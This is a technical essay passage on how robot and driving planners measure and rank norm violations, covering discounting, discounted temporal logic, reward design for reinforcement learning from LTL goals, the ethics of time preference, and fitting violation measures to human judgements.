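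Halder and colleagues measured the effect on a simpler problem with eight norms, each of which applied to one time step and conflicted with the others at random. With five levels per norm, one rounded solution violated the second norm more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third, something the exact solution could not do. Across 10,000 such problems, the extra violation shrank as the number of levels grew. With few levels in total, giving more of them to the higher-priority norms worked better, but from about 40 levels an even split worked better.

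For the driving experiments they used 31 severity levels for each of the ten lower norms. Each norm needs its own range of levels, because distances, speeds and comfort scores differ greatly in size. They set these ranges by hand and leave automatic scaling to future work. Their criticism that weights are hard to tune and need normalisation therefore partly applies to severity levels too, although a badly chosen range affects only how finely the planner distinguishes violations of one norm and does not change the order of priority.

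The two highest norms, on the car's physical limits and on collisions, have only one level above compliance. If every available trajectory ends in a collision, all of them get the same collision level, and the planner chooses among them using the lower norms. The collision norm doesn't distinguish a touch at walking pace from a crash at full speed, so the planner may choose the harder impact because that trajectory stays in its lane. Halder and colleagues note that other choices of levels are possible. An obvious option would be to add collision levels based on impact speed.

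## Discounting late violations: discounted sums and discounted temporal logic

Halder and colleagues' planner plans three seconds ahead, so every cost it compares is finite. But a patrol or a cleaning job may have no last step. If one robot breaks a norm at every step forever and another breaks it at every second step, both violation totals are infinite, and a planner cannot use them to compare the robots. A discount factor γ, like the one in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, makes both totals finite. At γ = 0.99, the second robot's cost is about half the first's.

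The norm itself can also include discounting. In a discounted sum, every violating step adds to the total penalty, and later steps add less. In discounted temporal logic, operators such as "always" and "eventually" give less weight to later steps, and penalties do not accumulate across steps.

### Discounted sums

With a weight of 1, the discounted sum for each of the four delivery plans is the total of γᵗ over the steps t at which the robot is closer than 1.0 m to someone. The sum is γ for plan A and γ⁷ + γ⁸ + γ⁹ for plan C.

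| Discount factor | A | B | C | D | Order, least bad first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.014 | 0.281 | C, D, B, A |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 2.151 | 0.512 | 0.968 | C, A, D, B |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 3.317 | 1.296 | 1.400 | A, C, D, B |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 4.803 | 2.768 | 1.931 | A, D, C, B |

With a discount factor of 0.99, violations are hardly discounted within ten steps, so the order is the same as for counting erased steps. At 0.8, plan C becomes the least bad, although the robot is too close for three seconds in plan C and for only one in plan A. Plans A and C swap places at a factor of about 0.854. Plan C gains only because its violations come late, and three seconds at 0.7 m are no more pleasant for the person at the handover than for someone at the start of the trip.

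Weighting each violation by its shortfall also accounts for depth, but the ranking is no more stable across discount factors. Plan C is the least bad at a discount factor of 0.8, with a score of 0.154, and the worst at 0.99, with a score of 0.830.

### Putting off a violation

Delaying a violation by one step multiplies its penalty by γ, so the same violation always counts for less later. If the robot in plan A passed the person at step 9 instead of step 1, at the same 0.4 m, the penalty at γ = 0.8 would fall from 0.8 to 0.134. A robot that can choose the moment will therefore wait, even if waiting helps nobody. It will also commit more violations if that delays them. At γ = 0.99, a planner will choose to crowd two people 69 steps from now rather than one person immediately.

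Waiting sometimes helps, as when the vacuum robot's puddle evaporates. A planner that minimises expected cost without discounting already favours waiting in such cases, because the violation may never happen. Discounting adds a reward for delay even when the violation is certain.

The same preference can keep a robot from ever finishing its job. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give an example in which a robot has to move along a row of positions from 0 to 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also stay at 0 and push against the wall, which costs 1 per step. Without discounting, pushing forever costs infinitely much. With a discount factor of 0.9, it costs 10 and the trip costs about 11.4, so the robot never leaves. By their formula, this happens at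 every factor below about 0.916. If the costs stand for norm violations, the robot commits a small violation forever to avoid larger ones that would soon end.

Georgiev and colleagues grant that discounting may suit very unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but they call it a heuristic and regard its use in robotics as dangerous. A careful choice of discount factor can avoid the problem, but the designer first has to know roughly how long the job takes and what the alternatives cost.

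The factor also has to change with the length of a time step, as in the vacuum robot's case. If γ applies to one second, a step of Δ seconds needs the factor γ^Δ. If a designer shortens the steps from one second to half a second but leaves the factor at 0.8, a violation's weight is multiplied by 0.64 each second instead of 0.8, and plan D overtakes plan A. A designer can set the factor more safely by choosing the delay after which a violation should count half as much. That delay is about 3 steps for a factor of 0.8, 69 steps for 0.99 and 693 steps for 0.999.

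### A logic in which "always" fades

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) grades how well a system satisfies a formula. Its example is the rule that every request eventually gets a response. In ordinary LTL, a system that responds at once and one that responds after a very long wait both satisfy this rule. The paper's logic instead gives each formula a value between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and adds a discounted version of "until".

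The fading follows a discounting function η, which starts at no more than 1, falls at every step and tends to 0. Examples are η(i) = λⁱ, with a discount factor λ, and η(i) = 1/(i + 1). Let φᵢ be the value of φ at step i. Then

φ U_η ψ = max over i of min( η(i) · ψᵢ , the smallest η(j) · φⱼ over all j < i ).

"Eventually" is "until" with a first part that is always true, so φⱼ = 1 at every step. Because η falls, η(j) is larger than η(i) for every earlier step j, and the second term in the minimum never decides the result. This leaves

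F_η ψ = max over i of η(i) · ψᵢ.

"Always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and negation subtracts a value from 1, so

G_η φ = 1 − max over i of η(i) · (1 − φᵢ).

If φ is either true or false at each step, 1 − φᵢ is 1 at the violating steps and 0 at the others. The maximum is then the largest η(i) among the violating steps, which occurs at the earliest violation. If that is step n, the value is 1 − η(n), and if the norm always holds, the value is 1. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) defines the fading "always" in the same way.

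| Plan | First violation | Value at λ = 0.8 | Value at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | step 7 | 0.790 | 0.068 |
| B | step 2 | 0.36 | 0.020 |
| D | step 2 | 0.36 | 0.020 |
| A | step 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Plan C is the least bad at every discount factor, because η falls for all of them. Plans B and D tie, although the robot is too close for five seconds in one and two in the other. As with the plain yes-or-no verdict, nothing the robot does after its first breach changes the value. The fading "always" improves on that verdict only by rating a plan as less bad when its first breach comes later.

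Almagor and colleagues start from propositions that are true or false, but the formula for G_η also works with graded ones. If 1 − φᵢ is the shortfall in metres, the measure of a plan's violation is its largest discounted shortfall. At λ = 0.8 this gives 0.063 for plan C, 0.064 for B, 0.128 for D and 0.48 for A. The depth of a violation now affects the result, but its duration and repetition still don't.

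The logic works better for grading delays, its original purpose. Under G(spill → F clean), the erasure cost is 1 however long a spill stays on the floor. With a fading "eventually", G(spill → F_η clean) has the value 0.512 at λ = 0.8 if the robot cleans up after three steps, and 0.107 after ten. The outer "always" stays undiscounted, so the robot gains nothing by having the spill later in the day. Almagor and colleagues' logic allows this mixture because it keeps the ordinary operators alongside the fading ones. An earlier discounted LTL, which used discounted sums, replaced the ordinary operators and so could not express a plain "eventually".

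With several spills, the slowest clean-up determines the value. Almagor and colleagues think this worst-case measure suits some systems, such as a disk whose repair procedure at first adds errors and then fixes more of them the longer it runs. Stopping that procedure early even once does a lot of damage.

If the discounting is exponential, checking whether a system's value reaches a given threshold is no harder in principle than checking ordinary LTL, because only a limited stretch of the future can matter. With λ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.1, an event more than ten steps away has a weight below 0.1, so the checker can ignore the difference between step 11 and step 1,000. If the logic also includes an operator that averages two values, some of these problems become undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

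### Fading norms in conflict

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) applied the logic to Markov decision processes, using a version in which every temporal operator discounts exponentially. They see it as an advantage that even when a formula can't be satisfied, its value is higher the longer the robot delays failure.

One of their examples, G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, combines two demands that cannot both hold, that p stay true forever and that p become false at some point. If p becomes false at step k, "always" has the value 1 − λᵏ, which rises with k, and "eventually" has the value λᵏ, which falls. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the combined value is highest when they are equal, at k ≈ log 0.5 / log λ.

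The office robot whose only way to the kitchen crosses the epoxy strip is in nearly the same position. Under G_λ ¬epoxy ∧ F_λ kitchen, with the kitchen one step beyond the strip, the robot does best to wait and cross at step 68 when λ = 0.99, and at step 3 when λ = 0.8. The damage to the floor is the same whenever the robot crosses, and a later crossing makes the owner wait longer. If reaching the kitchen were a fixed requirement with no deadline, a discounted sum would instead lead the robot to put off the crossing forever.

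Alur and colleagues accept such behaviour partly because fading makes norms learnable. Suppose a robot in a safe state has two actions. The first always keeps it there, and the second has a tiny probability δ of leaving for good at each step. Under the plain norm "always stay safe", only the first action is right, since the second eventually fails with probability 1. The smaller δ is, the more trials a learner needs to tell the actions apart, and it doesn't know δ. Under the fading norm, a run that fails after k steps still gets 1 − λᵏ, so if δ is small enough, choosing the second action loses little value.

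They prove that this holds for the whole logic. There is a learning algorithm that, with any chosen probability, follows a nearly optimal policy in all but a limited number of rounds, and the limit does not depend on the unknown probabilities. No such algorithm exists for ordinary LTL without extra information. The proof relies on the fact that only the first log ε / log λ steps can change a value by more than ε. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. The policy must take into account everything that happened in those steps, so the proof shows that learning is possible but does not give a practical method.

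Alur and colleagues have a more usable result for formulas whose operators all share one discount factor. They convert the formula into a reward machine, an automaton that gives a reward at each transition, so that the discounted sum of the rewards equals the formula's value. Standard learning methods then apply. If the operators have different factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, because how long the robot should stay in one place can depend on exactly how long it happened to spend in the previous one. Computing the best policy for such formulas was still an open problem, even when all the probabilities are known.

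### Finite horizons and long-run averages

A planner can also keep the total finite by counting only the first H steps, instead of gradually discounting later ones. With a horizon of seven steps, numbered 0 to 6, plan C has no violations, and with ten steps it has three. Kasenberg and Scheutz considered a finite horizon and judged it about as short-sighted as discounting. A horizon works well when the job has an end. The delivery plans end at step 10, so their plain sums of 1, 5, 3 and 2 need no discount. Georgiev and colleagues recommend stopping the count when the robot reaches its goal, because the total then stays finite as long as the goal is reachable.

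For a task that never ends, a planner can minimise the average violation cost per step over the long run. This average gives early and late steps equal weight, but any finite number of violations adds nothing to it. If the four delivery robots behave perfectly after the handover, all four plans average 0, and so does a plan that injures one person and never breaks a norm again. Kasenberg and Scheutz rejected the average for this reason and suggested that some hybrid might be better.

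One candidate is a Blackwell-optimal policy, which stays optimal for every discount factor above some critical value. Such a policy has the best long-run average, and temporary violations break ties between policies with the same average. Of the four delivery plans, plan A is Blackwell-optimal, with a critical value of 0.854. For the vacuum robot's choice about the glass, the critical value was about 0.995. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, describe two obstacles to finding such policies by raising the factor towards 1. Most learning algorithms become less stable as the factor approaches 1, and the critical value depends on how the environment behaves, which a learner doesn't know in advance.

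### Learning from temporal-logic goals

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so researchers who want a robot to learn from an LTL formula have to turn the formula into rewards. A natural scheme gives a reward of 1 whenever the formula's automaton is in an accepting state. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example of how this scheme can fail. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state at every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that recurs at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Action A is therefore certain to satisfy the formula, while action B satisfies it only with probability α.

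The discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B, so the learner picks B whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 it accepts an almost 50 percent risk of permanent failure, because success under B brings rewards twice as often. Raising γ makes this worse, since the threshold falls towards one half. Voloshin and colleagues state that the learner prefers B for every γ once α exceeds one half. This is slightly too strong, because the learner can still prefer A when γ is very small. Their conclusion still holds, since for any γ above zero there is some α below 1 at which the learner wrongly picks B.

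Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount factor only when the automaton visits an accepting state, so the time between visits doesn't affect the reward. They prove that the resulting policy's probability of satisfying the formula falls short of the best possible by at most 2 log(1/γ) times a number that measures how often failing runs visit accepting states before they fail. If that number is finite, the shortfall vanishes as γ approaches 1. *DeepLTL* (2024), a method that trains one agent for many LTL tasks, adopted the technique.

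Eventual discounting does not help much when the norm is a safety rule that the robot must break. The automaton for G(d ≥ 1.0 m) stays in its accepting state "intact" until the first breach. If it spends n steps there, the reward totals (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is the value of the fading "always" divided by 1 − γ. The learner therefore ranks delivery plan C first, B and D tied, and A last. After the first breach, the robot earns no more reward by keeping its distance.

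Other work looks for discounted rewards that preserve the original goal. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed rewards and discount factors so that a policy that maximizes the discounted reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under an assumption common in this field, that a suitable discount factor and upper limit on the rewards exist, but proving that they exist doesn't provide their values. Alur and colleagues point out that such methods rely on parameters that depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

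No scheme can avoid this dependence entirely, because no general translation from LTL to discounted rewards exists, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) explains from earlier work. The paper proves that LTL can be translated to long-run average rewards if the rewards can depend on a finite memory of the past. In its example of why memory is needed, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever has the same long-run average as one that never visits, unless the reward depends on whether the visit has happened. The paper also shows that a learner can approach the best policy by solving a sequence of discounted problems, but with no guarantee of when it gets close.

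Kazemi and colleagues train directly on average rewards, in one uninterrupted run without resets to a starting position. In their tests, this worked reliably where earlier methods failed. But they restrict it to goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "keep returning to the kitchen". This excludes rules such as "never enter", which a single step can break. Their reformulation F φ, "eventually φ holds from then on", would allow such a rule, but violations before that point would not count.

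### Is a later violation less bad?

If a step lasts one second and γ is 0.99, an injury ten minutes from now counts for about 0.24 percent as much as an injury now. With the vacuum robot's weights, the later injury has a discounted weight of 96, while damage to the robot now has a weight of 200, so the robot would let a person be injured ten minutes from now to avoid damaging itself now.

Economists call giving later effects less weight simply because they are later "pure time preference". It is debated in public policy, where the discount rate can decide whether a government acts to prevent harm in the distant future. The Ramsey formula, the standard tool for setting the discount rate, includes a rate of pure time preference. Frank Ramsey himself thought such a preference had no ethical defence and attributed it to a lack of imagination. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive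 delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

Derek Parfit argues against discounting for time by separating it from things that tend to go with it, such as uncertainty and the chance to invest. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he asks how much weight people should give to remote effects such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. One common reason for discounting such effects is that they are less certain. In *An attack on the social discount rate*, Parfit replies that people should then discount for improbability, and that discounting for time instead can lead to wrong conclusions because some remote effects are more certain than some near ones. Another common reason is that an early benefit can be invested to produce more benefits. Parfit objects that this holds only for some benefits. The investment argument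 has no obvious counterpart for personal space, since keeping a metre of distance today does not produce more distance later. Parfit made his case again in appendix F of *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Mogensen suggests that philosophers may have overlooked agent-relative reasons, the special reasons people have to care about those close to them, and that these might justify giving distant generations less weight. Parfit had already objected that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms. These reasons also give little support to a robot's discount factor, because the person it meets at step 7 is usually no more distant from anyone than the person it meets at step 1.

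A better defence of the factor treats it as a probability. Suppose the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step, perhaps because someone switches the robot off. The probability that it is still running at step t is γᵗ, so the expected total of undiscounted violations equals the discounted sum Σ γᵗ · Wₜ, where Wₜ is the severity of the violation at step t. A violation at step 100 then matters as much as one at step 0 if it happens, but it is less likely to happen. This is consistent with Parfit's argument, since it discounts for probability.

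It also means that a designer can be factually wrong about the factor. If the chance of ending at each step is a constant 1 − γ, the expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. A robot that works an eight-hour shift in one-second steps has 28,800 steps, so the matching factor is about 0.99997. That is well above the value at which the vacuum robot would clean up the broken glass even though doing so damages it. If the shift has a fixed end, a constant factor is the wrong model, because violations should keep their full weight until the end of the shift and have none after it.

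The defence covers only harms that stop when the process does. A robot stops crowding people when it is switched off, but someone can still step on broken glass left on the floor. A designer who discounts because the robot may be switched off therefore has to add a separate penalty, at the moment of switching off, for the harm the robot would leave behind.

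## Checking violation measures against human judgement: driving data

Each of the four delivery plans is the least bad under at least one measure, so we have to ask people which order they agree with. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) did this for driving in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They showed people two videos of a car handling the same traffic situation and asked which drive was more reasonable. Then they checked how often a ranked list of rules, with a violation score for each rule, gave the same answer.

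### 40,560 judgements of simulated driving

Most of the team worked at Motional, a company that develops driverless cars. They built 92 traffic situations in a simulator and 576 drives through them, about six per situation. The 65 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judge had to have a good record on the site, have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, and pass a test of easy comparisons. They made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs of drives, about 24 per pair.

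Helou and colleagues deliberately included hard choices. On 763 pairs, more than 90 percent of the judges agreed, but on 180 they split 60 to 40 or closer. To get one "correct" answer per pair, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns many pairwise choices into a single score for each drive, and counted the drive with the higher score as the more reasonable one. The median judge agreed with these answers 84.1 percent of the time, so a ranking method that reaches about 84 percent does as well as a typical judge.

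The situations take place in sunny weather on two simple maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never react to the car. The videos did not always make clear whether a collision had happened. Helou and colleagues also note that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation, and the seriousness of many violations depends largely on speed. The judges were also watching from outside, and a pedestrian whom the car passes at arm's length might rank the same two drives differently.

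### How the rules score and rank a drive

Experts wrote 14 rules, and each rule has its own violation score. These are some of them:

| Rule | What raises the violation score |
|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Each collision, with more for a harder impact |
| Keep clear of pedestrians | Coming closer; the required distance grows with the car's speed |
| Stay in lane | Going further into another lane |
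| Drive on the correct side of the road | Staying longer on the wrong side and going further into it |
| Keep to the speed limit | Staying longer above the limit and going faster |

The last two rules combine depth and duration. Helou and colleagues mention the L2 norm as an example of such a score for the speed limit. It squares the excess speed at each moment, adds up the squares over the drive and takes the square root. Driving 10 km/h too fast for four seconds scores the same as 20 km/h too fast for one second. For the four delivery plans, this score gives the order B, D, C, A, the same as the power mean with exponent 2. Unlike the power mean, it does not divide by the length of the trip, so a long stretch without violations does not lower the score. None of the 14 scores depends on when in the drive a violation happens.

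The team ranked drives using a rulebook, a framework that Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules in which one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or their order can be left open. To compare two drives, a program finds the highest-priority rule that each one breaks. The drive that breaks the less important of these two rules is rated more reasonable. If both drives break the same top rule, the one with the lower violation score is rated more reasonable.

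The degree of violation therefore matters only in the second case. If one drive hits a car and the other strays an inch over the lane line, the rulebook ranks them without using a score.

### How often the rulebook matched the judges

The experts set the priorities without seeing any of the judgements. Their rulebook gave no answer for 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because it does not rank crowding a vehicle on the left against crowding one on the right. On the other pairs, it matched the judges 78.9 percent of the time.

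Helou and colleagues compared this with models trained on the judgements. The models received the same 14 scores for each drive, and the team tested them on traffic situations that were not in their training data. The rulebook leaves some pairs undecided, so the team added a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data, to decide them.

| Model | All pairs (%) | Pairs split 60–40 or closer (%) | Pairs with over 90% agreement (%) |
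|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3 | 60.9 | 93.3 |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum of scores) | 79.1 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| Rulebook with small decision tree | 78.4 | 57.4 | 86.8 |
| Single decision tree | 76.4 | 56.5 | 86.4 |

The results in the first column carry margins of 2.4 to 3.5 points, so the rulebook and the weighted sum did about equally well. That is a good result for a list written in advance. These data therefore give little reason to choose between strict priorities and a weighted total like the one Kasenberg and Scheutz use. Every method does badly on the pairs that divide the judges, where the correct answer is close to random. The errors in the last column are harder to excuse because these are the clearest cases. The rulebook scores 86.8 percent there and gets about 100 of 763 wrong.

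The comparison is less informative about the violation scores themselves, because all the models used the same 14 scores and differed only in how they combined them. The accuracy figures therefore cannot show whether people care more about the worst moment, the total time or some mixture. The evidence on that comes from individual pairs where the judges disagreed with the rulebook.

### Pairs where the judges overruled the rulebook

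In one pair of drives, the car changed lanes in the first to keep its distance from a pedestrian who was not on the road, and stayed closer in the second. The rulebook counts the second drive as a violation, but all 14 judges preferred it, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the required distance may be too strict. Adding up the shortfalls differently would not fix this, because the error is in the required distance, from which every shortfall is measured.

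A second pair of drives involved pedestrians on the road. One drive scored worse on the clearance rule, but 33 of 34 judges preferred it because the car in the other drive was going much faster. The rule already required more distance at higher speeds, but apparently the increase was too small. For the delivery robot, this suggests that a shortfall of 0.3 m at walking pace and one at a crawl may not be equally bad, although every measure applied to G(d ≥ 1.0 m) treats them as equal.

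The third case is a problem for strict priorities. In one drive, the car badly crowded a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which breaks a higher-priority rule. The rulebook ranks the first drive higher, but all 14 judges chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data. The severity levels of Halder and colleagues, described earlier, would not solve the problem unless the designer widened level 0 to include small violations. Level 0 covers only full compliance, so even a tiny breach of the higher rule would outweigh a large breach of the lower one.

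A weighted sum handles this case, but it can go wrong where priorities are most useful. In one pair, the car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 judges preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. Both the random forest and the logistic regression selected the drive that hit the pedestrian. About 14 percent of all pairs contained a collision, so the models were trained on many of them. Helou and colleagues say they could have given such pairs more weight in training, but leave open how best to build expert knowledge into learned models.

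The judges' choices also pointed to missing rules on comfort and on giving way at crosswalks. Adding rules makes the priorities harder to set by hand. With fourteen rules, someone already has to decide the order of 91 pairs, which by the paper's formula allows up to 3⁹¹ rulebooks, a 44-digit number. Helou and colleagues expect that data will be needed to narrow the choice.

### Inferring weights from behaviour

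If a designer cannot say how much each norm matters, a program can try to infer it from someone's behaviour. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, by Kasenberg and Scheutz, computes a weight for each norm from a list of norms in LTL and a record of an agent's behaviour. In Kasenberg's description, the planner for the vacuum robot finds the policy with the lowest violation cost under a trial set of weights. The program then measures how far this policy is from the observed behaviour, using relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It adjusts the weights to shrink the difference and repeats until the resulting policy approximates the observed behaviour.

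A companion method looks for the norms themselves by searching for short formulas that the observed agent violates much less than an agent acting at random would. Kasenberg reports that it found norms that explained the behaviour in several simple domains, and plans to combine the two methods to learn several norms and their weights together.

Behaviour usually narrows the weights down only to a range. Suppose that, in the phone-call scenario, an observer sees an agent warn the person and leave the glass on the floor. If the other weights and the discount factor match those in the simulation, the observer can infer only that the weight on damage is above 103.96, so it could be 110 or 20,000.

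Any error in the assumed cost also distorts the estimated weights. Suppose the agent gives damage a weight of 200 and has a discount factor of 0.999, so it vacuums the glass. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the weight is below 103.96, little more than half its true value, because the observer attributes the agent's choice to a lower concern about damage when it is due to patience.

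Behaviour may also be a poor guide to what people want from a machine. Kasenberg warns that observed behaviour may be a compromise between inconsistent principles. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which drivers tended to want an automated car to drive differently from how they drive themselves.

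### Inferring weights from choices

Karagulle and colleagues therefore ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. They score the trajectories with weighted STL, the version of worst-moment scoring that puts weights on the parts of a formula and the moments in time. A program searches for weights that give the preferred trajectory the higher score in as many pairs as possible. It only needs to search between 0 and 1, because scaling the weights down in the right proportions never changes which trajectory scores higher.

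In a pilot study, eight people aged 25 to 35 each compared 50 pairs of simulated trajectories in each of two scenarios, one with a car coming to a stop sign and one with a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The program fitted weights to 35 of the pairs and predicted the choices for the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits. Trying 1,000 random sets of weights and keeping a good one worked as well as any other way of fitting them. It predicted 77.0 percent of the choices at the stop sign and 91.4 percent at the crosswalk. Two standard methods without temporal logic predicted 75.7 and 76.7 percent at the stop sign and 88.4 and 88.7 percent at the crosswalk.

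The larger difference was in safety. For one participant, the researchers trained the standard methods only on rule-obeying trajectories, then tested them on pairs of one obeying and one violating trajectory. The standard methods picked the obeying trajectory in 40 and 31 percent of cases. Weighted STL always picks it, because a positive weight cannot turn a negative score into a positive one. For the same reason, it has to discard any answer in which a person prefers a violation, such as a rolling stop.

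But the participants saw only trajectories that obeyed the rules, so their choices show which kind of compliance they prefer. This can mislead a planner that has to choose between violations. Suppose a robot has a distance norm and a speed norm, with margins on a common scale. Plan P obeys the distance norm by 0.4 and the speed norm by 0.2, and plan Q does the reverse. Someone who cares more about distance picks P. But the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins, so P scores higher only if distance has the *smaller* weight. With weights of 1 for distance and 3 for speed, P scores 0.4 and Q scores 0.2.

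Now the robot has to break one of the norms by 0.2. Breaking the distance norm scores −0.2 and breaking the speed norm scores −0.6, so the robot crowds people, even though the person who trained it cares more about distance. This happens because a larger weight moves any score away from zero, which makes an obeyed norm's score less likely to be the minimum and a broken norm's score more likely to be. Mehdipour and colleagues' 2020 formula avoids this reversal because it weights obeyed and broken norms differently. Anyone who fits the simpler version should include pairs of violations in the questions.

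Ordinary robustness also handles the stop-sign scenario badly. The norm requires a speed of exactly zero, and no trajectory can satisfy an exact equality with room to spare, so even a perfect stop scores no more than 0. Karagulle and colleagues get around this with a signal that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it is not. That lets the program rank cars that stop. But a car that creeps past the sign and one that races past it both score minus infinity, so the scores no longer show how severe a violation is.

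The later paper *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* finds better weights without asking more people, by replacing random sampling with a mixed-integer program. Weights multiply margins, which is difficult for such a program to handle, so the method takes logarithms to turn each product into a sum. This requires values of one sign, so the program first drops every part of the formula whose sign differs from the overall verdict, since such parts can never decide the score. For a violating trajectory, only the broken parts remain, so a comparison of two violations gives information only about the norms that at least one of them breaks.

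The method's robot test used five pairs of trajectories with constructed preferences, and reversing one preference changed the robot's route. The other test learned weights from the finishing order of three Formula 1 races at Monza and predicted the order in 2025. With all cars included, it got 85.3 percent of pairs right, against an average of 78.8 percent for random sampling. Leaving lap times out of the formula improved the fit to the earlier races to 90.2 percent but lowered the 2025 result to 64.7 percent, well below random sampling. Choosing the weights that fit best is risky when there are many weights and few examples. Human judgements are usually scarcer than race results, and Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 comparisons could overwhelm a participant.

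*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also learns from choices between two options, but it learns preferences among formulas.

### What fitting cannot correct

Suppose a person prefers plan B, in which a robot spends five seconds at 0.9 m, to plan A, in which it spends one second at 0.4 m. If the measure counts steps, plan B's penalty is five times the weight and plan A's is the weight once. Plan A has the lower penalty for every positive weight, so no amount of data will make the fitted measure match this person's preference. The pedestrian pair in the driving data has the same problem. If the clearance score ranks two drives in the wrong order, a larger weight on that score only increases the error's effect.

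Weighted STL is more flexible because each moment can have its own weight, so it can match a person's judgement for the wrong reason. Suppose the person thinks plan B is worse than plan D because its violation lasts longer. Judged by the worst moment alone, B looks better, with a score of 0.1 against 0.2 for D. A program can reverse this ranking by giving step 3 a weight of 3 and every other step a weight of 1. Plan B is too close at step 3 and plan D is not, so B's score rises to 0.3 and D's stays at 0.2. The weights now fit the person's judgement perfectly, but they emphasise step 3 instead of measuring duration. If both robots set off one second later, D scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3, so the measure wrongly ranks D as worse.

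The remedy is to fit the form of the measure along with the weights. In the power mean, for example, the exponent p sets how much depth counts relative to duration, and a few well-chosen questions can narrow down its value. Someone who prefers B to A has a p above about 0.90, and someone who prefers D to B has a p below about 1.32, so a person with both preferences is close to the plain mean (p = 1). Timing needs a separate question. A researcher could show people plan C and a copy of it in which the three close seconds come at the start, so that only the timing differs. If people have no preference between the two, their judgements don't support a discount factor.
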